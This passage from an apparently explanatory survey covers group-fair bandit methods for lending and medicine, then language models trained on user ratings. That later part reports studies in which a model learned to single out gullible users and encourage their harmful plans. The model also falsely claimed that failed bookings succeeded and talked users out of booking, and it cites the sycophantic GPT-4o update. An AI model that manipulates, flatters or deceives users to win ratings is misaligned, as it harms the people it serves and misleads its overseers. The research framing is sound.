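| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
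| All ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

When the groups are races, bargaining more than triples race C's gain, from 7.6 to 24.6, and total regret rises by only 1%. When they are age groups, the gain of patients under 70 rises from 13.1 to 15.4, and total regret rises by about 2%. (Baek and Farias write that race B and the older patients benefit, but their figures show that race C and the younger patients do.) They suggest that bargaining helps more when the groups are races because the model's inputs include a patient's age but not race. Patients of different races can therefore have identical inputs, which makes a result for one directly useful for the other.

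Nash bargaining would do little for S, the excluded group in the lending example. If only loans to S can show whether S repays, the groups cannot share the testing. PF-UCB should still explore enough to stop refusing S eventually, but KL-UCB would too.

### Guarantees for every listed group

Nash bargaining compares each group with what it would achieve alone. Blum and Lykouris use a harder baseline, the best available rule for the group. They show how a policy can approach that baseline for every group on a list, even when the groups overlap.

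They adapt a method called sleeping experts, in which a learner takes advice from experts who are not always available. Here an expert is just a decision rule, such as approving everyone with a credit score above 650. The method works like this:

1. For each group, make a copy of every rule that the evaluator wants to compare the policy with. The copy is awake only when a member of that group arrives. Rules meant for the whole population get copies that are always awake.
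2. When an applicant arrives, pick one of the awake copies at random, in proportion to their weights, and follow its decision. An older woman wakes the copies for women, for older people and for older women, as well as the general ones.
3. Once the outcome is known, work out what each awake copy would have lost. Copies that would have done better than the policy gain weight, and copies that would have done worse lose it.

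Let $N$ be the total number of copies and $T(g)$ the number of members of group $g$ who have arrived. Blum and Lykouris prove that group regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T(g)\log N}$ for every group, while overall regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$. Dividing the first bound by $T(g)$ gives the loss it allows per member. With $N=1{,}000$ and constants ignored, this is about 0.26 for a group of 100 and 0.026 for a group of 10,000. Refusing everyone in S loses 0.2 per member, so the guarantee does not rule out refusing all 100 members. It rules out refusing every member only after about 170 have arrived, which takes about 17,000 applicants.

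A lender can list many groups with only a modest increase in the bound on total regret. Suppose it has ten general rules and ten rules for each of 99 groups, which makes 1,000 copies. The bound is then $\sqrt{\log 1000/\log 10}$, or about 1.7, times what it would be with the general rules alone. Roughly doubling the number of groups adds only another 5%. The lender can also add a rule later, for example when an outside auditor finds one that would serve a group better, and the guarantee for that rule covers the rounds from then on.

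However, a group that proposes its own rules can sometimes do better by withholding one. Blum and Lykouris prove this for AdaNormalHedge, the algorithm they use to set the weights. They can remove the incentive to withhold rules by running a separate algorithm for every combination of group memberships, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of groups grows.

### When the lender sees only accepted applicants

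Step 3 requires the lender to know how every rule would have done, including rules that would have approved someone the lender refused. Blum and Lykouris handle missing outcomes by letting the policy take a loss of 1 to learn a person's outcome. This loss is at least as large as the loss from approving the person, so their bounds also hold for a lender who explores by making loans.

They give three methods, none of which is best in every case. The last column shows how many members of S must arrive before the bound falls below 0.2 per member, assuming ten groups, $N=1{,}000$ and a 1% share for S, and ignoring constant factors.

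| Method | Order of group regret | Members of S needed |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes observed | $\sqrt{T(g)\log N}$ | 170 |
| Separate learning for each combination of groups | $2^{\lvert G\rvert/3}\,T(g)^{2/3}\sqrt{\log N}$ | 2.3 million |
| One exploratory decision in every $T^{1/3}$ arrivals | $T^{1/6}\,T(g)^{1/2}\sqrt{\log N}$ | 23,000 |
| Phases that adapt to the groups' sizes | $\lvert G\rvert\,T(g)^{3/4}\sqrt{\log N}$ | 300 million |

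Here $|G|$ is the number of groups. The first of the three methods explores separately for each set of applicants who belong to exactly the same groups, and there can be up to $2^{|G|}$ such sets. The third method ends a phase as soon as any group has had $T(g)^{1/4}$ arrivals during that phase, and picks a random exploration point for each group.

The middle method needs by far the fewest members in this example, but its bound depends on $T$, the size of the whole population. It divides all arrivals into phases of length $T^{1/3}$ and explores on one person in each phase, whichever groups that person belongs to. A group therefore gets about $T(g)/T^{1/3}$ of the exploratory decisions. Sleeping experts keeps the regret on those decisions to about the square root of their number. But each one stands in for a whole phase, so the lender has to multiply by $T^{1/3}$, which gives

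$$T^{1/3}\sqrt{\frac{T(g)}{T^{1/3}}}=T^{1/6}\,T(g)^{1/2},$$

leaving out the logarithm. With 10,000 applicants, S gets only four or five exploratory decisions. If more people from other groups apply, the phases get longer and the same 100 members of S get even fewer. For a group that grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the bound per member falls only as $T^{-1/12}$, so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many applicants.

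Total regret also rises, from order $\sqrt{T}$ to order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, that is an increase from 1,000 to 10,000 units, ignoring constants and logarithms. Blum and Lykouris argue that $T(g)^{2/3}$ is the best order one can hope for when the policy incurs a loss for every outcome it observes. They left open whether a method could achieve it without a factor that grows exponentially with the number of groups.

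These bounds are weak partly because they hold for any sequence of applicants, including one designed to mislead the lender. If S has a stable repayment rate, the lender can do much better by running a separate bandit algorithm for S, which approves its members until the evidence against them is strong enough. Suppose only 30% of them repay. Lai and Robbins's lower bound implies that an algorithm that performs well whatever the repayment rate needs about $12\log T$ loans to conclude that S is below the break-even rate of 50%. With a million applicants, this is about 170 loans, which lose 34 units. A single trial of 25 loans would lose only 5 units, but the lender would never correct a wrong result. If 70% of S repay, the test loans are good decisions, and the lender avoids the 2,000 units of regret it would incur by refusing all 10,000 members.

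### More rules, more groups and faster rates

Blum and Lykouris's method keeps one copy of every rule for each group, so it is too slow when there are very many rules, such as all possible linear models. Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, instead use one expert per group, a learning algorithm that trains only on that group's members. When someone arrives, the method picks among the experts for that person's groups, then updates all of those experts with the outcome. For a group of size $T(g)$, the method adds regret of order $\sqrt{T(g)\log|G|}$ to that of the group's own learning algorithm.

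They tested the method on medical costs and census incomes, with linear regression as the learning algorithm. The table gives regret, measured in squared prediction error relative to the best linear model for each group.

| Data and group | Members | Regret, one model for all | Regret, group method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs, smokers | 274 | 5.06 | 1.47 |
| Medical costs, everyone | 1,338 | 1.13 | −3.43 |
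| Incomes, Black people | 4,694 | 6.16 | 2.79 |
| Incomes, second-smallest racial group | 471 | 3.55 | 3.48 |
| Incomes, smallest racial group | 406 | 3.28 | 3.21 |
| Incomes, everyone | 49,531 | 18.25 | −18.51 |

The group method did not increase total regret here. Total regret became negative, because the method combines different models for people in several groups and so can predict better than any single linear model. But the two smallest racial groups gained almost nothing, probably because a few hundred people are too few to train a good separate model. When the learner has to pay for outcomes, Acharya and colleagues get the same dependence on the whole population as before, $T^{1/6}\,T(g)^{1/2}$.

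Their method still has to go through the list of groups in every round, which is impossible if the groups are, say, all the regions that a weighted sum of features can define. Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, replace the list with a search. In each round, an optimisation program repeatedly searches for a group and a rule that would have done much better for that group than the policy did. The program adds a little random noise each time so that it finds a range of such pairs. The policy then chooses its probability of approval to limit the worst increase in regret over these pairs.

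For groups defined in this way, their main bound is of order $\sqrt{dT\log T/\sigma}$, where $d$ measures how complex the groups and rules are, and $\sigma$, which is at most 1, is smaller when an adversary can choose the applicants more freely. Even with $d=\sigma=1$, the bound is about 300 after 10,000 rounds, so it gives no useful guarantee for a group of 100. Deng and colleagues prove bounds that are smaller for smaller groups under further conditions, such as when the learner knows in advance every combination of features that can appear. They list the general case with infinitely many groups and rules as an open problem.

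A lender may learn faster if it has a representative sample with outcomes for everyone in it. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) proved in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that a sleeping-experts method can reduce the excess loss per member from order $\sqrt{\log N/T(g)}$ to order $\log N/T(g)$, where $T(g)$ is now the expected number of group members in the sample. With $N=1{,}000$ and constants ignored, the figure falls from 0.26 to 0.07 for a group with 100 expected members, and from 0.026 to 0.0007 for one with 10,000.

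The faster rate requires the group's best rule to be clearly better than the others. For yes-or-no predictions, this holds if the rule makes the best possible prediction for every member and no member's probability of repaying is too close to one half. S meets this condition if one of the rules approves all its members, since each of them repays with probability 0.7. The same method keeps the slower guarantee for groups that don't meet the condition, so the lender does not need to know which groups do. It is not enough for the best rule to be better on average over the whole group. Sun and colleagues construct problems with overlapping groups in which the best rule is better on average but every method still learns at the slower rate.

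The proved bound also has large constants. For a group like S, it multiplies $\log N/T(g)$ by at least 28, so if the group has 100 members, the bound is above 1, the largest possible loss. The result does not apply to a lender's own repayment records when the lender chose whom to approve.

### Minimising the worst group's regret

Blanchard and Goyal propose an algorithm, Col-UCB, that keeps the largest group regret low when groups share their results. It works as follows:

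1. Test every action a minimum number of times.
2. Calculate an upper and a lower limit for each action's average reward. An action remains a candidate for a group as long as its upper limit is at least as high as the best lower limit among the group's actions. A group with one candidate left has found its best action.
3. Take all the actions that are still candidates for undecided groups, and divide the testing so that the one with the fewest expected tests in the next round gets as many as possible. No group's estimated loss per round may exceed a cap, which falls as the results accumulate.
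4. Let each group test these actions with the probabilities from step 3, and otherwise take the action that looks best for it.

Groups that have already found their best action therefore keep helping the others, but only where this costs them little.

Col-UCB's largest group regret is within a factor of order $\log^2 T$ of the best possible in the worst case. Sharing may help less than expected when the groups have different actions. If every set of actions has at least $H$ groups per action that can help test it, with $H$ at least about $\sqrt{T}$, the largest regret is at most of order $T^{2/3}/H^{1/3}$. By this bound, halving a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ over a million rounds would take about 8,000 groups per action. The groups can do better when they have the same actions or when the shared actions are nearly the best for many of them.

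Blanchard and Goyal's theorems do not bound total regret, and the hospital example shows how high it can be. The lowest possible regret for the worst group is $7.5\log T$, which requires B to take a quarter of the tests. B's regret is then more than twice what it would be alone, and the total of $15\log T$ is higher than if the groups had never shared results. Minimizing the worst group's regret is reasonable if the hospital thinks B's patients owe something to A's, but B would have good reason to withdraw.

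The minimum number of tests is another practical problem. With Blanchard and Goyal's constants, each action must be tested more than 13,000 times over a million rounds, although they did not try to keep the constants small. Their model also gives every group the same number of decisions, so a lender would have to rescale the losses before using this criterion to protect S.

### Learning from past decisions

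A lender that does not want to experiment can use an offline bandit method, which chooses a policy from records of earlier decisions. To account for groups, the lender can set a minimum average reward for each group or limit the gap between groups, then look for the policy with the highest total reward that meets this condition. The minimum is safer because a lender can meet a gap limit by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

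Learning in this way requires no extra exploration, but its results depend on the quality of the records. In the earlier example, 25 random loans among 2,500 members of S gave an estimated value of 0.22 per member for approving everyone in S. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.42. The lender could not be confident that approving everyone in S would meet even a minimum of 0.1.

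### Uniform fairness and tampering

Under Zhang and Wang's uniform fairness, a policy may favour an option in any context or round only if that option is actually better there. For linear problems in which few people are close to the borderline between two options, they find that this requirement raises the lowest possible regret over $T$ rounds from order $\log T$ to order $\log^2 T$. Ignoring constants, that is an increase from about 14 to about 191 over a million rounds.

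A rough calculation shows where the extra factor comes from. After $t$ rounds, an ordinary policy's estimate of the difference between two options is off by about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so it makes mistakes only for people whose true difference is smaller than that. They make up about $1/\sqrt{t}$ of the population and lose at most about $1/\sqrt{t}$ each, so the average loss in that round is about $1/t$, which adds up to about $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. A uniformly fair policy has to be right in all contexts and rounds at once, so it needs a wider safety margin of about $\sqrt{\log T/t}$. It must choose both options equally often for everyone within that margin. Its average loss per round is then about $\log T/t$, which adds up to about $\log^2 T$.

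Zhang and Wang also show that slight tampering with the observed rewards can cause persistent unfairness without changing the order of regret. This can happen because regret weights a wrong choice by the reward lost, while uniform fairness forbids it however small the loss. Suppose a seller fakes a few good reviews, and the marketplace then always shows 1% of visitors that seller instead of a better rival. If the rival is better by only 0.001 for these visitors, regret rises by 10 units over a million rounds, which would be hard to notice. The rival still loses all of those visitors, so anyone who relies on uniform fairness should check which options the policy shows in each context, as well as its regret.

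### Choosing a method

The first thing to establish is whose outcomes the learner will see, since this rules out more methods than the choice of criterion does.

| Outcomes available | Aim | Method | Price or main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for the chosen action, with actions that several groups share | Divide the cost of exploration so that every group gains | PF-UCB (Baek and Farias) | Total regret 1–2% higher for warfarin, 11% in the hospital example |
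| Same | Keep the largest group regret low | Col-UCB (Blanchard and Goyal) | Total regret 50% higher in the hospital example |
| For everyone, with a short list of rules | Approach the best rule for every listed group | Sleeping experts (Blum and Lykouris) | Weak guarantee below a few hundred members |
| For everyone, with very many rules | Same | One learner per group (Acharya and colleagues) | Little gain for the smallest groups |
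| For everyone, with too many groups to list | Same | Search for badly served groups (Deng and colleagues) | Main guarantee does not improve for smaller groups |
| A representative sample, collected in advance | Same | Sleeping experts with faster rates (Sun and colleagues) | Needs a clearly best rule for the group |
| Only for accepted people, whose behaviour may change | Same | Sleeping experts with random exploration (Blum and Lykouris) | Total regret of order $T^{2/3}$ |
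| Only for accepted people, with a stable repayment rate and a known group | Stop wrongful exclusion of that group | Separate bandit algorithm for the group | About 170 loans in a million applications if 30% repay |
| Past decisions only | Meet a minimum reward for each group | Offline bandit with a constraint | Cannot assess groups that were always refused |
| Only for the chosen option, in contexts that vary continuously | Never favour a worse option | Zhang and Wang's uniformly fair algorithms | Regret of order $\log^2 T$ instead of $\log T$ |

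## Language models trained on user ratings

Once a lender has made a loan, it can trust the repayment record, so the problems so far have been getting outcomes and combining them. For a chatbot, the recorded outcome is often the user's own rating, and some users give high ratings to answers that harm them. Splitting the ratings by group does not reveal this harm, because the harmed group's ratings are high.

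Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely. Many of the ratings have come from paid annotators, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such clicks.

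### Training on simulated users

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in four settings:

- Therapy. The user describes a problem such as gambling or heavy drinking and wants encouragement to carry on.
- Booking. The chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always fails, but the user cannot see this.
- Advice. The user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, then decides.
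- Politics. The user asks a question that gives away a political opinion.

Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these examples, then collected new conversations with it.

When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about taking medicines from work and selling them. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed. In the booking setting, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

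Not all therapy users would realistically reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two types. "Gameable" users give high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others prefer sound advice. Each user's profile included character traits, such as being easily convinced by the therapist or making decisions independently. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

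Selecting extreme ratings may help explain how so few people can have this effect. If all gameable users' conversations were among the highest-rated sixteenth, this 2% of users would supply 32% of the thumbs-up examples.

The model could identify gameable users without a profile that described them as gullible. In another test, gameable users differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue, and the model learned to use that difference. When half of all users were gameable and both types began with identical messages, so that the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

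### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.

In other runs, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at identifying as harmful.

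Public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language did not reveal the problem, because the trained model scored the same as the original when 2% of users were gameable. This is expected if the harmful behaviour appears only when a conversation contains cues that the benchmark questions lack. The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable check, because it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

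These 2024 results come from simulated users. The researchers acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails, and they did not test whether real people would give the same ratings. They also trained three sizes of another model, Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and found harmful behaviour in all three. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

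### Why splitting the ratings by group does not help

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 200 are gameable. A candid policy gives everyone sound advice, which the gameable users rate 5 and the others rate 7. A manipulative policy gives the others the same advice but gives the gameable users encouragement for their harmful plans, which they rate 9. Suppose also that we could measure each reply's true value to the user on the same scale, and that sound advice is worth 7 to everyone and harmful encouragement is worth 2.

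| | Candid policy | Manipulative policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, all users | 6.96 | 7.04 |
| Average rating, gameable users | 5 | 9 |
| Average rating, other users | 7 | 7 |
| Average welfare, all users | 7.00 | 6.90 |
| Average welfare, gameable users | 7 | 2 |

Manipulation raises both the overall average rating and the harmed group's average. Group regret calculated from ratings is also misleading. Gameable users rate the manipulative policy highest, so it has no regret, while the candid policy has a regret of 4 per member. When regret is calculated from welfare instead, the candid policy has no regret and the manipulative policy has a regret of 5 per member.

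Changing how the ratings are combined will not fix this. No user rates the manipulative policy lower than the candid one, so any criterion that never falls when someone's rating rises will rank the manipulative policy at least as high. Such criteria include ordinary averages, $p$-means, rank-weighted averages and the average over the worst-off fraction of users.

Using the worst group's average rating as the criterion makes the error larger. Manipulation raises that average by 2 points, from 5 to 7, but raises the overall average by only 0.08. A developer who trained for the worst-rated group would have 25 times as large an incentive to manipulate.

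Ratings broken down by group can still help an evaluator decide what to investigate. If one small group's ratings jump from 5 to 9, the chatbot may have started helping these people or flattering them. To tell which, the evaluator needs a measure of welfare that does not come from the reward.

### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training was designed for a different problem, in which groups have different preferences and rate replies accurately. The usual way to train a language model on ratings, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one reward model to everyone's choices between pairs of replies. If most people like cheerful film reviews and a minority likes short ones, the language model learns mainly to write cheerfully.

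Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how badly a single reward model can represent a minority. With two equally large groups of simulated users, it predicted the choices of one group correctly 70% of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing. Their alternative works as follows:

1. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, refit each model to its users, and repeat until the groups settle.
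2. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model.
3. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The researchers used GPT-4 to judge replies from the trained models against replies from the original model. For one group, the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 60% of comparisons. The model trained with a single reward model won 52% when the groups were equally large and 45% when the other group was ten times as large. The 52% is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 60%, because the MaxMin-RLHF result also appears to come from equally large groups.

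MaxMin-RLHF fits each reward model to one group's data alone, which makes small groups harder to help. In *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), it needed a minority share of about 20% before the minority did roughly as well as the majority. Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn a set of shared traits from everyone's data, then use each group's data only to decide how much weight each trait should have for that group. This raised win rates by up to 20%. *MPO* (2025) describes training for the worst-off group as unstable and computationally demanding, and *APPA* (2026) reports that it lowers overall performance. *APPA* instead adjusts the groups' weights during training, which improved both the average result and the worst-off group's result in most of its tests.

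A newer method handles overlapping groups and lets the policy treat them differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that, with enough data, no listed group on average much prefers any fixed way of choosing replies to their policy. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the welfare from the best fixed choice by the welfare from the learned policy, so a lower ratio is better. For the worst group, the ratio averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

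To turn preferences into welfare, Brodkey and colleagues assume that a person with utilities $U(a)$ and $U(b)$ for two replies chooses $a$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(U(a)-U(b))}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. The assumption is reasonable for coffee, because people who prefer one coffee probably do enjoy it more. But suppose gameable users choose harmful encouragement over sound advice 90% of the time. The formula then implies that the harmful reply is better for them by $\ln(9)/\beta$, or about $2.2/\beta$. More choices of the same kind would only make this wrong conclusion more certain.

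The guarantee can even require the policy to give harmful advice. Suppose the policy gives gameable users sound advice with probability $h$. A rival policy that always encouraged them would win 90% of comparisons against sound advice and lose 10%, so its average advantage over the policy would be $0.8h$. If gameable users are a listed group, the method has to make this advantage very small as data accumulate, so $h$ must approach zero. The limit on how far the policy may move from a reference model could prevent this, but only if it rules out a rival that nearly always gives the harmful reply. Otherwise, listing gameable users for protection would cause the policy to give them harmful advice more often.

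MaxMin-RLHF could have the same effect without a list. Gameable users make distinctive choices, so its first step might put them in a group of their own, with a reward model that gives higher scores to harmful encouragement. If they were also the least satisfied group, the next updates would train the language model to give them more of it. This follows from the method's objective, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not test it.

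### Evidence from real users

Real users sometimes rate potentially harmful conversations more highly than others. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for those that could give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases most often involved false beliefs, and these occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

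The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. All three types received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did conversations in which users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not reflect their values, and many of these users expressed regret. Ratings may therefore show only the harm that users notice.

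The study does not show that training on these ratings caused the behaviour. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit problematic replies, and used the reward model to choose among them. Selecting replies this way neither reduced nor substantially increased the rate of problematic replies, so the reward model did not favour problematic replies as strongly as the raw ratings might suggest.

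*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) uses experiments on simulated people to study how misalignment can emerge when language models compete for an audience's approval.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

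Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. The release finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

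This shows that a worse model can get higher aggregate user approval in a real product. The new reward signal may not have been the only cause, since OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's account does not include ratings by group or the number of people harmed. The sycophancy was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days, but manipulation of 2% of users could take much longer to detect.

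### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentages of users who show signs of acute distress or strong attachment. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive (cited in Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*). The last column multiplies these percentages by that number.

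| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the numbers would count them more than once. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably.

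These groups contain many people but, like S in the lending example, are too small to change an average much. The figures do not show that ChatGPT or its training caused anyone's distress. Many of these people may have been unwell before they used it, or may have used it because they were unwell, and there is no comparison with similar people who did not use it.

### Measuring welfare separately

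Clinicians can grade the replies. For OpenAI, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. These grades do not depend on whether the user liked the reply, but they do not measure what happened to the user afterwards.

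Experiments can measure some of those effects directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures changes in people's beliefs and behaviour after conversations about public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. An evaluator running such an experiment should recruit extra people from small groups, as a lender can make extra test loans to S.

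A developer that looked only for users with a previous diagnosis would miss many cases of "AI psychosis". Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis.

Automatic detection also produces many false alarms when a condition is rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 would have these signs. The detector would flag 630 of them and about 9,990 other people, so only about 6% of those flagged would have the signs.

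A developer could add a welfare measure to the A/B tests it already runs to check whether an update increases harm to users. If 0.15% of users normally show signs of suicidal planning and an update raises this to 0.18%, the test would need about 290,000 users in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Random assignment would separate the effect of the update from distress that users already had. The evaluator would still have to check whether the update had put more people in distress or had only made people more willing to talk about it.
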